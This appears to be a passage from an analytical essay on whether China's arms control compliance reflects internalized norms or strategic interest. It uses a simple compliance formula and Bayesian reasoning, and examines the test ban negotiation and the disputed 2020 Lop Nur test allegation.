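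The instrumental reading does not imply that states usually cheat. Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar, set out to show in *How International Law Works* (2008) that selfish states would often comply. Thompson, discussing the book, summarises its three mechanisms: a state fears that others will stop cooperating in return, that they will punish it, or that they will no longer trust it as a partner. One can combine these in a simple rule. A state complies when

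R + pS + dB > C

R is the reputation the state would lose by breaking the treaty, p is the chance that others would detect the breach, and S is the penalty they would then impose. B is the benefit the state gets from other parties' restraint, and d is the chance that their restraint depends on the state's own. C is the burden of complying, which rises with the depth of the treaty.

The numbers here are only illustrative, and their units are arbitrary. Suppose C is 10, R is 3, S is 20, d is 0.5 and B is 4. If inspectors would catch one breach in five, the left side is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which is less than C, so the state breaks the treaty. If they would catch half, the left side is 3 + 10 + 2 = 15, and the state complies. The two sides are equal when p is 0.25.

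| Situation | R | pS | dB | N | Total | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verification (p = 0.2) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 | Breach |
| Strong verification (p = 0.5) | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 10 | Compliance |
| Strong verification, but a treaty twice as costly | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 20 | Breach |
| Weak verification, with a norm that officials hold | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 10 | Compliance |

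The third row illustrates the point made by Downs and colleagues that inspections and penalties sufficient for a modest treaty will fail for a deep one. The last row adds N, which measures how much officials mind breaking a norm they hold themselves. On the socialization reading, China's N grew while it took part in arms control institutions. Even a small N can matter. In the example, any value above 1 changes the outcome because the other terms already bring the state close to complying.

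Where penalties and reciprocity are weak, R and N matter much more. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects that none of Guzman's three mechanisms really applies to some treaties among many states. For example, a country that suspects China of making biological weapons cannot retaliate by making its own without breaking its promise to every other party. If S and dB both fall to zero, the state in the example has only its reputation to lose, and it will keep a treaty only if C is below 3. The instrumental reading therefore predicts that China will keep treaties without inspections or penalties only if they require it to give up very little.

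The rule overstates the effect of reputation. An undiscovered breach does not harm a state's reputation, so R should count only in proportion to p. With that correction, the total under weak verification falls from 9 to 6.6, and the state needs a detection rate of about 35 percent before it complies. N would apply in full even to a secret breach, because it comes from officials' own belief that a weapon is wrong or their habit of taking its absence for granted.

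### American pressure

In one variant of the instrumental reading, American incentives and threats were decisive in China's compliance. Medeiros argues in his study of 1980 to 2001 that they played a "significant and enduring role" in China's changing policy on nuclear and missile exports.

The clearest example is China's sale of Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. According to Gill and Medeiros, American satellites photographed the missiles being loaded in Chinese ports and again when the same ships reached Iran, but Beijing still did not admit the sale. In October 1987 the Reagan administration stopped easing its controls on technology exports to China. By March 1988 China had privately assured Washington that it would end the sales, and the administration resumed easing the controls in return. Detection had been close to certain all along and only the penalty had changed, which supports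 Iklé's point that detection alone does not deter violations.

On nuclear exports, Washington's reward was to activate the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement, which had gone unused for over a decade. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) lists what China did before the Clinton administration agreed to do so. In 1997 Beijing adopted nuclear export controls, promised to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of states that agree on which nuclear exports require inspection. The Iran promise went further than the NPT, which permits peaceful nuclear trade with members that accept inspections. In early 1998 American officials quietly raised a planned sale of nuclear-related chemicals to Iran, and Chinese officials investigated and cancelled it.

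Pressure worked less well on missiles. By 2001 Washington had imposed sanctions on China three times over its missile exports. In the early 1990s China agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among supplier states, in return for the lifting of sanctions. But it accepted only the original 1987 guidelines, which cover missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and not the annex that lists components. Chinese companies then helped Iran with a missile that had a range of only 180 kilometres. Some of the production equipment they reportedly supplied could also be used for longer-range missiles. Gill and Medeiros conclude that the companies sold aggressively without technically breaking any Chinese commitment.

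Pressure alone can't easily explain the contrast, since the same government applied it in both cases. Medeiros attributes the contrast partly to how far Chinese officials had accepted each norm, along with their administrative capacity and foreign policy priorities. His first factor is close to N. An instrumental reader can answer that C was higher for missiles, because the missile regime was a suppliers' arrangement that China had not helped to design, and missile exports gave Beijing something to bargain with. By 2001 Beijing was implicitly linking its position on missile exports to American plans to provide Taiwan with missile defences. In the terms of the rule, its restraint depended on Washington's.

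Medeiros adds that years of high-level American diplomacy taught Chinese officials to see some of these pledges as political bargains that depended on relations with Washington. If so, the pressure that produced compliance also made that compliance easier to withdraw. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Beijing suspended nearly all its arms control talks with the United States until July 2000. Yet officials from the two countries still met in Beijing during the freeze to prepare for the 2000 review conference of the NPT, a treaty with a worldwide membership.

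The United States influenced China through academic exchange as well as threats and rewards. From the early 1980s Stanford University invited Chinese scholars to study arms control, and Chinese alumni of such American exchanges later founded research programmes at Fudan University and elsewhere in China. Medeiros counts the growth of this community of Chinese specialists among the effects of American policy. Because pressure and persuasion often came from the same country in the same years, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Other countries also applied pressure. Gill and Medeiros describe the push for the test ban and for military openness as the work of many governments, and describe only the pressure over arms sales to Iran as mainly unilateral.

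### Can the instrumental reading be wrong?

The weakest point of the instrumental reading is R, the value of China's reputation. If China keeps a burdensome treaty that others can barely verify, a defender of the reading can say that China's reputation must have been worth more than people thought. If China breaks the same treaty, the defender can say that reputation was worth little. An analyst who estimates R only after seeing what China did can therefore explain any outcome. C has the same problem, since an analyst can infer that any treaty China joined must have imposed little burden because China joined it.

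In *Beyond Realism*, Yeo argues that China is unlikely to accept nuclear limits because it would see them as an attempt to curb its rise in international standing. He then proposes that Washington and Beijing present arms control as a mark of responsible leadership, so that both would gain prestige by agreeing to it. Both arguments are plausible, but if a desire for prestige can lead China either to refuse a treaty or to sign one, it cannot by itself predict which China will do.

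Reputation is also an odd explanation for realists to use. Downs and Jones call it the "linchpin" of the theory Mearsheimer set out to refute, that institutions help self-interested states cooperate. Mearsheimer later claimed that realism had "swallowed up" this theory, and Logan quotes the claim with approval in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*. But if China keeps a treaty to protect its reputation, and the treaty defines what would damage that reputation, then the treaty has changed what China does. Someone who explains China's record this way can still deny that Chinese beliefs changed, but can no longer claim that institutions have no independent effect.

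The instrumental reading can be tested if its defenders specify their rule in advance. In Guzman's narrow account of reputation, a state needs a good name only to find partners for future agreements. If so, China should care about audiences that have something to offer, and care less as it needs them less. Gill and Medeiros note that China made many of its concessions during a diplomatic campaign to repair its image after the Tiananmen killings. A richer and less isolated China should therefore be less willing to make sacrifices for approval. If it kept making them, particularly for states with little to give in return, that would count against the instrumental reading.

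The best independent evidence for C, the cost of a commitment, is what the people who would bear it said before China signed. Chinese weapons scientists had deep reservations about the test ban, and the army resisted openness about its forces, which suggests that both commitments required some sacrifice. A scholar who argues that China gave up little needs a reason to discount those objections. Scholars who prefer the socialization reading likewise need independent evidence for N, the influence of norms. If they detect a norm only when China complies, it explains no more than a reputation whose value is adjusted to fit the outcome.

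## How can an observer tell an internalized norm from strategic compliance?

Officials who have internalized a norm follow it because they think it right or take it for granted, even when breaking it would benefit them. Officials who comply strategically follow it only while it serves them, so the two groups behave alike until breaking the norm becomes advantageous. When China complies, an observer can infer that reputation, penalties, reciprocity and officials' own scruples together outweighed the burden of complying, but not how much the scruples contributed.

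*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) argues that evidence for norms is always indirect, but so is evidence for interests and threats. Observers therefore should not assume by default that compliance is strategic. The political scientist Ian Hurd, quoted in *Why Comply?* (Checkel, 2001), similarly argues that analysts can explain any act as if it were self-interested, but should prefer that explanation only if it describes the actor's real motives better than other explanations do.

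Better evidence comes from situations in which one of the motives has dropped out, or in which pretending would be expensive.

| What to observe | Favours the socialization reading | Favours the instrumental reading | How easily a government can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct when the burden rises | China keeps the commitment and takes the loss | China leaves, stalls or reinterprets the text | Hard, because the loss is real |
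| Conduct when nobody is checking | Archives and defectors later reveal no breach | They reveal a hidden programme | Easy, sometimes for decades |
| Reaction when others breach | China criticises friends too, and keeps its own promise | China criticises only rivals, or copies the breach | Protest is easy, restraint is hard |
| Arguments in internal documents | Officials appeal to the norm among themselves | They appeal to it only in public | Hard, unless the writers expect a leak |
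| Domestic law and staff | Both outlast a change of leader and sometimes defeat powerful interests | Both fade when priorities change | Passing a law is easy, enforcing it is hard |
| Response to its own breach | China admits the breach and repairs the damage | China denies it, or defends it as right | Excuses are easy, repairs are hard |

### When the burden rises or nobody is checking

Because of the selection effect, compliance in the first years is weak evidence of an internalized norm. A state's response to a burden that nobody foresaw is more informative, because that burden cannot have influenced its decision to join. Suppose a rival's new weapon makes a banned one far more valuable to China, while inspections and penalties stay the same. The instrumental reading predicts that China will leave or cheat soon after doing so becomes advantageous, while the socialization reading predicts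 that it will keep complying for some time longer.

A government can fake this only by bearing the loss, which would make sense if it were building trust for a larger deception later. A breach under extreme pressure does not prove that the norm was never internalized, because internalized behaviour can still lose out to competing values (Kelman 2006, *Interests, Relationships, Identities*). The amount of pressure it took is therefore better evidence than the breach itself. China gave way to fairly mild pressure when it left the UN arms register in 1998, and it resumed reporting in 2007, after Washington had dropped the Taiwan entries. But reporting was voluntary, and Taiwan is the issue on which Beijing is least flexible.

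An experiment Kelman published in 1958 shows why unobserved conduct is so informative. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The recordings presented the speaker as having power over rewards, as attractive, as a credible expert, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with only a reminder of the speaker, and one with neither. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only under surveillance. Those who heard the attractive speaker showed it when they were reminded of him, and those who heard the expert showed it in all three conditions.

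The experiment measured students' opinions, which may not predict how governments behave. But it suggests looking at treaties without inspectors, where strategic compliance should weaken and internalized compliance should persist. Conduct under such treaties is hard to observe, and evidence arrives years later, when an archive opens, an accident happens or an insider defects. The discovery of one secret laboratory can show that a government did not internalize the norm, but finding none is weak evidence that it did, because a government that controls its press and archives can hide violations for a long time.

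### When others breach

If a rival cheats and China then does the same, reciprocity is enough to explain it. If China keeps its promise even though it could gain by cheating too, its officials may believe in the norm, or they may fear penalties that the rival escaped.

Finnemore and Sikkink say that people recognise a breach of a norm by the disapproval it provokes, so a government that has internalized a norm should disapprove of anyone's breach. Condemning a partner is better evidence of this than condemning a rival, which requires no sacrifice and may even be useful. Beijing protected Syria over chemical weapons, which counts against the idea that it holds the ban as a universal principle. Chinese officials could still regard the weapons as unthinkable for China. That narrower norm is mainly what a treaty needs to restrain China itself, but China would have to hold the broader one to help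 enforce the treaty.

### What officials write and what they build

Checkel developed a way to test whether officials mean what they say. He interviewed 85 people involved in debates over European norms on citizenship and minority rights, mainly in Germany and Ukraine, and went back to some of them later. He asked them to rank coercion, bargaining, emulation and persuasion by how well each described what had happened in the small meetings they had attended. He compared their answers with press coverage, specialist journals and confidential documents of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that promoted the norms. Someone who only pretends to have been persuaded will tend to give different reasons in different settings, while someone who mimics others to save effort will have few reasons to give.

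This method is difficult to apply to China. Johnston had interviews but no general access to officials' files. Even the full files would be biased, because officials write memos to persuade their superiors. A diplomat who believes in a treaty may defend it to a sceptical Politburo purely as good for China's image or security. Internal papers that argue from China's interests are therefore weaker evidence of strategic compliance than they seem. Those that appeal to the norm itself are stronger evidence of socialization, because the writer had no foreign audience to impress.

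Domestic institutions are easier to see. Checkel measures how firmly a norm has taken root by whether organisations have built it into their work and whether legislators have written it into law. His German case shows how long an entrenched norm can last. Until 1999, Germany's citizenship statute rested on a 1913 law that defined citizenship by descent. That law survived the fall of the Kaiser, the Weimar Republic and Hitler, and it slowed Germany's adoption of newer European norms.

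A state can also pass new laws without changing how it behaves. According to a policy memo published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, formal institutions and legal norms changed fastest in the former Soviet states, while everyday conduct changed much more slowly. Russia and Ukraine both wrote the European Convention on Human Rights into their law, which let their citizens appeal to a court in Strasbourg. Russia ceased to be a party in September 2022, after the Council of Europe expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine.

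The existence of export control rules and arms control specialists is therefore weak evidence that China has internalized the norm. Stronger evidence would be a case in which regulators blocked a profitable sale by a well-connected state company though no foreign government had complained, or in which the specialists won an argument against the army under a leader who had no particular interest in their work.

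### Denial, excuse and defence

How a government talks about its own breach shows whether it recognises a norm, but a government can recognise a norm without holding it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States keeping landmines in South Korea. Washington explained at length why it needed them there, which it would have had no reason to do if it had not recognised an emerging norm against the weapon. A government that makes an excuse accepts the rule and claims an exception. One that denies the facts also concedes that the act would be wrong, or at least that others think so. One that defends the act as right rejects the rule or appeals to a different one.

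Excuses are easy to make, so they don't show whether a government believes in a norm or is only being prudent. For individuals, Kelman draws a finer distinction. He expects people who break a rule imposed from outside to feel fear or embarrassment, people who fail in a role they identify with to feel guilt or shame, and people who betray their own values to feel regret or disappointment in themselves. Governments don't have these feelings, but their officials do, and some eventually write memoirs that may reveal them. Until then, the best available sign is what the government does after a violation is exposed, because opening the site to inspectors or prosecuting the people responsible is harder than issuing a press statement.

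Finnemore and Sikkink observe that people take a fully internalized norm for granted, so conforming to it provokes no reaction. If no Chinese official proposes building a weapon, no one will write memos against building it. An outsider who finds no internal debate therefore cannot easily tell whether officials found the weapon unthinkable or just unattractive.

### Weighing one piece of evidence

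Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such observations without pretending that any of them is decisive. It compares how strongly each reading expected what happened:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence on the socialization reading ÷ chance of the evidence on the instrumental reading)

Suppose an analyst assigns a probability of 50 per cent to each reading, internalized norm and strategic compliance. China then signs a treaty that requires nothing new of it. This had a probability of 0.9 under either reading. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the analyst should stay at 50 per cent, even after ten signatures of the same kind.

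Under the socialization reading, the probability that China would accept a burdensome limit that nobody can verify was 0.6. Under the instrumental reading it was 0.15, because a government might misjudge the burden or receive something valuable in exchange. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4, so if China accepted such a limit, an analyst who began with even odds would move to 80 per cent for the socialization reading, and a sceptic who began at 20 per cent would move to 50 per cent. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows why a single burdensome act can outweigh a long list of easy ones.

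A refusal is also evidence, though weaker evidence than an acceptance. The chance of a refusal was 0.4 under socialization and 0.85 under strategic compliance, a ratio of about 0.47, which lowers the probability of socialization from 50 to 32 per cent. Analysts who count only the treaties China accepted will therefore overstate the case for socialization.

The result depends heavily on the 0.15. If a defender of the instrumental reading raises that figure to 0.4 after the event, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability of the socialization reading falls from 80 per cent to 60. With the original 0.15, two independent acts of this kind would raise that probability to 94 per cent. But if the same diplomats agreed to both limits in the same year as parts of one bargain, the second act adds very little evidence.

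A government that intends to cheat may also readily accept an unverified limit, because nobody can check its compliance. Where cheating is easy, the instrumental reading's figure should be much higher than 0.15, and signing is much weaker evidence of an internalized norm. The example works only if the burden starts at once and is hard to evade, as when a government has to close a facility that others can watch.

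### Is "China" the right unit?

Mao (2019) compared Chinese conduct under three norms in *China and International Normative Order*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, and found a different result for each. This gives reason to doubt the assumption behind all of the above, that China has one attitude to international norms that evidence can reveal.

| Norm | Mao's finding | What an instrumental reader would say |
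|---|---|---|
| Common but differentiated responsibilities in climate policy, under which richer countries must do more | Full compliance | The norm favours a country that negotiates as a developing one |
| Nuclear non-proliferation, as applied in UN sanctions on North Korea | Partial compliance | Beijing dislikes the weapons but fears the collapse of a neighbour |
| International adjudication of the South China Sea dispute | No compliance | A tribunal could reject claims that Beijing will not give up |

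The last column shows that compliance falls as the burden rises, which fits the instrumental reading rather well. Mao explains the pattern differently. States often leave norms vague so that they can agree on them, and then disagree about what the words require and therefore what counts as compliance. On his account, China broadly accepts the norms in principle but disputes whether or how they apply to a particular case, and its interpretations follow from competing stories that Chinese officials tell about what kind of state China is.

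This makes evasion hard to recognise, because a government that wants to escape a rule will also say that the rule applies differently. But a government that disputes a rule may be acting in good faith. Kelman describes people who have internalized a system's values as less obedient than people who merely identify with their role in it, because they judge for themselves whether a demand is legitimate. An official who cared about non-proliferation might think that a given sanction would make North Korea more dangerous. One way to tell evasion from sincere disagreement is to check whether the government applies its interpretation consistently, even when that works against its interests.

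Three norms are too few to show which explanation is right, because they differ in vagueness, burden and subject all at once. But Johnston (2019), like Mao, finds variation. *China in a World of Orders* argues that there are several international orders, in fields such as trade, military affairs, human rights and the environment, and that China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. Answering critics of American engagement with Beijing, Johnston (2019) likewise stressed the "considerable diversity" of Chinese policies towards norms and institutions. This position is more cautious than the claim that China as a whole has become socialized.

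An estimate of 80 per cent that China has internalized one norm does not automatically apply to another norm, or to every Chinese agency. The Foreign Ministry, the army and the state companies that export missile parts have behaved quite differently. It is more useful to ask whether the officials who control a given activity have internalized the norm that governs it. For a weapon, those officials are usually soldiers and engineers, who spent much less time in Geneva than the diplomats did.

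### How other great powers behave

China's refusal of the South China Sea arbitration looks less distinctive when compared with American conduct. In 1985 the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice, and it rejected the judgment the following year. A refusal that other great powers would also have made reflects how great powers behave and is weak evidence about whether China in particular has been socialized.

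The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence against trusting unverified treaties. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositaries. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to hide the expansion of its weapons work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

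The Soviet Union would have passed several of the easier tests. It had signed early, its experienced arms control diplomats had sat in the Geneva talks long before China joined them, and it publicly supported the ban on biological weapons. It failed the most important test, which was its conduct when nobody was checking. Its denials show that Soviet leaders knew the weapons were disreputable, but not that this restrained them. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he toured their sites in 1991. Suspicion of others can thus undermine a norm even among people who might otherwise have accepted it.

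The United States has more often left treaties openly. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty forbade, as the instrumental reading predicts when the burden rises. In 2019 it left the treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia for five years of violating it. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. In 2020 the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory, again citing Russian violations. All three treaties allowed withdrawal with notice, so none of these exits was a breach. An open exit at least gives other parties time to prepare, which the Soviet method did not.

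China has not withdrawn from any of the main arms control treaties it has joined since 1980, but comparing that record directly with the American one would be unfair. The treaties that the United States abandoned restricted its missile defences and its missiles, or opened its territory to foreign aircraft, and China never accepted comparable limits. The United States has also stayed in the treaties the two countries share, including the NPT and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. China, Russia and the United States have all stayed out of the Ottawa Convention on landmines, so China's refusal to join is weak evidence of anything peculiar to China. The comparison would be more informative if China kept a limit under pressure that had driven the United States or Russia to abandon a similar one.

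## Why did China sign the nuclear test ban, and has it kept to it?

The test ban is the hardest case to explain by self-interest, because nobody offered China a reward that obviously matched what it gave up. Gill and Medeiros describe it as the first multilateral treaty in which China accepted verifiable limits on its own weapons.

### The negotiation

On 5 October 1993, the same day it set off a nuclear explosion, the Chinese government promised to help conclude a test ban "no later than 1996". *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an insider's account by Zou Yunhua published by Stanford University, begins with this promise.

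The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing between 1990 and 1992, and France had paused. Formal talks began in Geneva in January 1994. Rebecca Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, writes that China was not ready to stop and carried out one or two tests a year while its diplomats negotiated.

Other governments also wanted exceptions. France and Britain proposed allowing small tests of warhead safety, but gave up the idea in 1995. The United States and France then committed to banning explosions of any size, a standard known as zero yield. China had strong views on peaceful explosions and on the treaty's entry into force. Johnson (2009) places the arguments over both mainly in the final year of the talks in *Unfinished Business*, a history based partly on the reports she sent from Geneva at the time.

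| What China asked for | What the final treaty provides |
|---|---|
| An exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions | A ban on them, which a review conference may reconsider every ten years if a party asks |
| A pledge by all nuclear powers never to use the weapons first | Nothing |
| Protection against abuse of on-site inspections | Inspections only if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve |
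| Entry into force only after every state able to test has joined | Entry into force only after 44 named states have ratified |

The peaceful explosions threatened the treaty, because weapon designers can learn much the same from a blast meant to dig a canal as from a weapon test. The review clause let China accept the ban without formally abandoning its position. The clause has had no practical effect, since no review conference can meet until the treaty is in force. The treaty left out the no-first-use pledge. China was tougher about inspections and entry into force, and on these it got much of what it wanted.

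Meanwhile China became more isolated over nuclear testing. In December 1995 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution urging a halt to testing. France carried out six final tests and stopped in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing. China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium the same day.

The Geneva talks ended in August without consensus because India objected, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. China signed on 24 September and was the second country to do so, after the United States, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

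### What China gave up

China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, later described how much more testing experience the United States had than China. In *US can untie the nuclear knot*, Sha (2014) counted 1,032 American tests, more than half of all those ever conducted, and 45 Chinese ones.

| State | Tests | Last test before the treaty | Tests for each Chinese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,032 | September 1992 | 23 |
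| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 | 16 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | 5 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | 1 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | 1 |

Britain had tested no more often than China, but it could draw on American designs and test results. China had no such partner.

Warhead designers check their computer models against the results of past explosions. China, with 45 tests, has far fewer results to use than a country with a thousand, so it can be less sure of any design that departs from those it has already exploded. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, a paper also published by Stanford, compares the maturity of the nuclear powers' programmes and their preparations for an end to testing. It concludes that a ban would constrain China more than any of the others.

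Nuclear testing would have served Chinese officers' plans. Johnston's *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (1996) draws on military writings that foreigners rarely saw. Many favoured limited deterrence, the ability to fight and control a nuclear war at several levels, and Johnston found none that explicitly rejected it. Some writers wanted short-range battlefield nuclear weapons, and a designer would normally want to test a new small warhead before relying on it.

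Although the ban left the number of warheads alone, this was a substantial sacrifice, and it explains the weapons scientists' deep reservations.

### Standing and isolation

Johnston argues that China's concern for its standing outweighed these reservations. The General Assembly vote shows how many states were watching, and by holding out China would have blocked a treaty that almost every developing country supported. Olson notes that Johnston looked for rewards or sanctions big enough to explain the signature and treated those he found as secondary. Johnston's explanation is social influence rather than persuasion, since he does not claim that the officials who gave way came to think nuclear testing was wrong.

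The Chinese government's own explanation is consistent with the socialization argument. Its July 1996 moratorium statement presented the halt in testing partly as a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons. Zou says China stopped testing partly to reassure others that it would sign the treaty, and partly to show that it was adapting to a worldwide trend towards cooperation and nuclear cuts.

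Both documents were written for foreigners, so they are weak evidence of what officials told each other. Sha describes an internal argument in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). He recalls arriving in New York for the 1995 conference that would decide how long the NPT should last. He had worked for years with the American envoy Thomas Graham for an indefinite extension, but learned at the last minute that Beijing had decided to support only 25 years.

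Sha persuaded his superiors to reverse the decision, and recalled using three arguments. First, many of the states sponsoring indefinite extension were developing countries friendly to China, and opposing them would be "politically wrong". Second, a 25-year limit might encourage other states to prepare to build weapons when it expired. Third, the sponsors already made up more than half of the treaty's 178 members, enough to win the vote, so China's opposition would achieve nothing.

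Only the first of these arguments is about standing, and Sha calls it "a very powerful argument". The second is about China's interest in having few nuclear rivals, and the third is about futility. Sha's story concerns the NPT, but the same conference called for a test ban by 1996, and he was leading China's negotiations on it. His story shows an envoy bringing the views of an outside audience into a closed debate in Beijing, which is how Johnston says social influence reaches a government.

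The interview has weaknesses. Sha was speaking 21 years later, gave himself the leading part, and misdated China's entry into both the NPT and the IAEA. China's long resistance to the pressure is a bigger problem for Johnston. It tested in the same month as the NPT conference, voted against the General Assembly's appeal that December, and tested again in 1996. India faced almost the same pressure and never signed, though it had exploded only one device, in 1974. China signed after exploding 45.

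### Rival explanations of the signature

That contrast supports the simplest instrumental account, in which China signed because it had finished the tests it needed. The 1993 promise gave its laboratories three years' notice, and they kept testing for almost all of that time. Zou writes that China had already built an effective force for self-defence and would keep its weapons safe and reliable without explosions. But finishing the tests only made the ban less of a burden. The United States, France and Russia could make the same claim with much more evidence, and China's scientists would have had no reason for deep reservations if the last tests had given them everything they wanted.

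Others have suggested that technology replaced the tests. The Japan Times column *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) assumed that China expected a technical breakthrough, and mentioned a New York Times report that the United States had offered China computer-simulation technology. A faster computer would have helped, but it could not supply the missing test results. The column also predicted that China would resume testing because its arsenal was incomplete. China has not openly done so in the 27 years since.

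A third possible reason is that China signed to protect its aid from Japan. Japan suspended its grants to China after the test of May 1995, and that August froze them for the rest of the year. According to Gill and Medeiros, some analysts believed that China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. Japan also considered withholding its low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding, but never did. After China signed, the two governments began negotiating a new package of about $5.3 billion, and Japan restored the grants in March 1997. The threat to the loans may have encouraged Beijing to stop testing. But China carried out its 1996 tests while the grants were frozen, which suggests that it could tolerate losing them.

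Sha says that Washington also "exerted great pressure upon China", though he does not say what kind. Neither he nor Zou mentions a particular reward, but Zou says that Beijing's priority was economic development, which needed peaceful surroundings. A treaty that reassured neighbours, foreign lenders and Washington would serve that goal even if none of them had offered anything specific.

The treaty also bound China's rivals, which should matter more to a realist than the aid. Sha saw the ban as a way to stop the nuclear powers improving their weapons, and hoped a second treaty, on weapons material, would stop them building more. But freezing quality also preserved the American lead over China, which Sha thought was the real aim of the United States. Binding India would have been a clearer gain, which helps explain why China insisted that the treaty require India's ratification to take effect.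 China still signed after India refused to join.

Together, these explanations make the burden of signing look smaller and identify some benefits, but only China's concern for its reputation seems able to explain the rest of the decision. Realists can reply that China needed a good reputation for its economic growth, but they would then be conceding that the treaty itself changed what China did. The most plausible account is that the last tests made the burden tolerable and the fear of isolation then led China to sign, which supports the weakest form of the socialization reading.

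### Signed but not ratified

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999. In 2014 Sha said he personally thought the National People's Congress had also hesitated "because of US behavior", and that China would definitely follow if the United States ratified. Two years later he said the ban was still "in reality enforced" for the nuclear powers, and that he thought the danger of a violation was small.

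Ratifying before the United States would require almost nothing of China while the treaty is not in force, since China already says it does not test. It would also embarrass Washington. A government eager to lead on the norm would have good reason to ratify, yet China has not done so in 30 years. On an instrumental reading, Beijing may be keeping a bargaining chip and more freedom to act. Social influence explains the delay equally well, because China is not isolated while the United States has not ratified either. The delay is harder to explain if China has internalized the norm.

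China's conduct as the ban became more burdensome counts more in its favour. The Stanford paper on China's security policy listed three things that would ease China's concerns about the ban: deeper cuts by the largest nuclear powers, a no-first-use commitment from all of them, and adherence to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States and Russia made further cuts, but the general no-first-use commitment never came and the United States left the missile treaty in 2002. China also did not openly test in reply when its neighbours India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. Sha says he drafted the five powers' response, which led to a Security Council resolution condemning both countries.

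This resembles the best evidence there could be of a norm, which is a state keeping to a limit as it grows more burdensome and others ignore it. But strategic restraint could produce the same conduct. An open Chinese test would have freed the United States and Russia to resume testing, and their laboratories could have interpreted the new results using far more data from past tests. China could also answer missile defences by building more warheads of existing types, which the ban allows. China's public restraint therefore shows that it valued the moratorium, but not why. Whether China has also refrained from testing in secret is now in dispute.

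### Did China test in June 2020?

In August 2019 the State Department reported "concerns" about activity at Lop Nur, China's old test site in the western desert, and said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not allege a violation. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls DiNanno's statement the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory.

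DiNanno said that China had hidden its explosions by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. On 17 February, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* also reports his claim that the data fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake.

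The station belongs to the treaty's own monitoring network, which is run by the CTBTO in Vienna. On the day of the accusation, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that the system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February he gave the readings for the time Yeaw had named. Yeaw had spoken of one explosion, but the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level. The CTBTO could not confidently say what had caused them from these data alone. Its published coordinates put them about 60 kilometres apart, although stations locate such weak signals imprecisely.

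NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors earthquakes and explosions, also found a small signal from the region but could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. An explosion pushes outwards on the rock and produces mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake usually produces strong shear waves as two masses of rock slide past each other. The signal had strong compressional waves, as expected from a blast, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it.

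Satellite images were equally inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. The report found no seismic event at the site in the geological databases it searched, only a magnitude 4.1 earthquake that day about 200 kilometres away, which was probably unrelated. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) re-examined the day's records by comparing their waveforms, a method that can recover weak signals. He leaves open whether there was a test too small for the network to detect, an event that its analysts missed, or no event.

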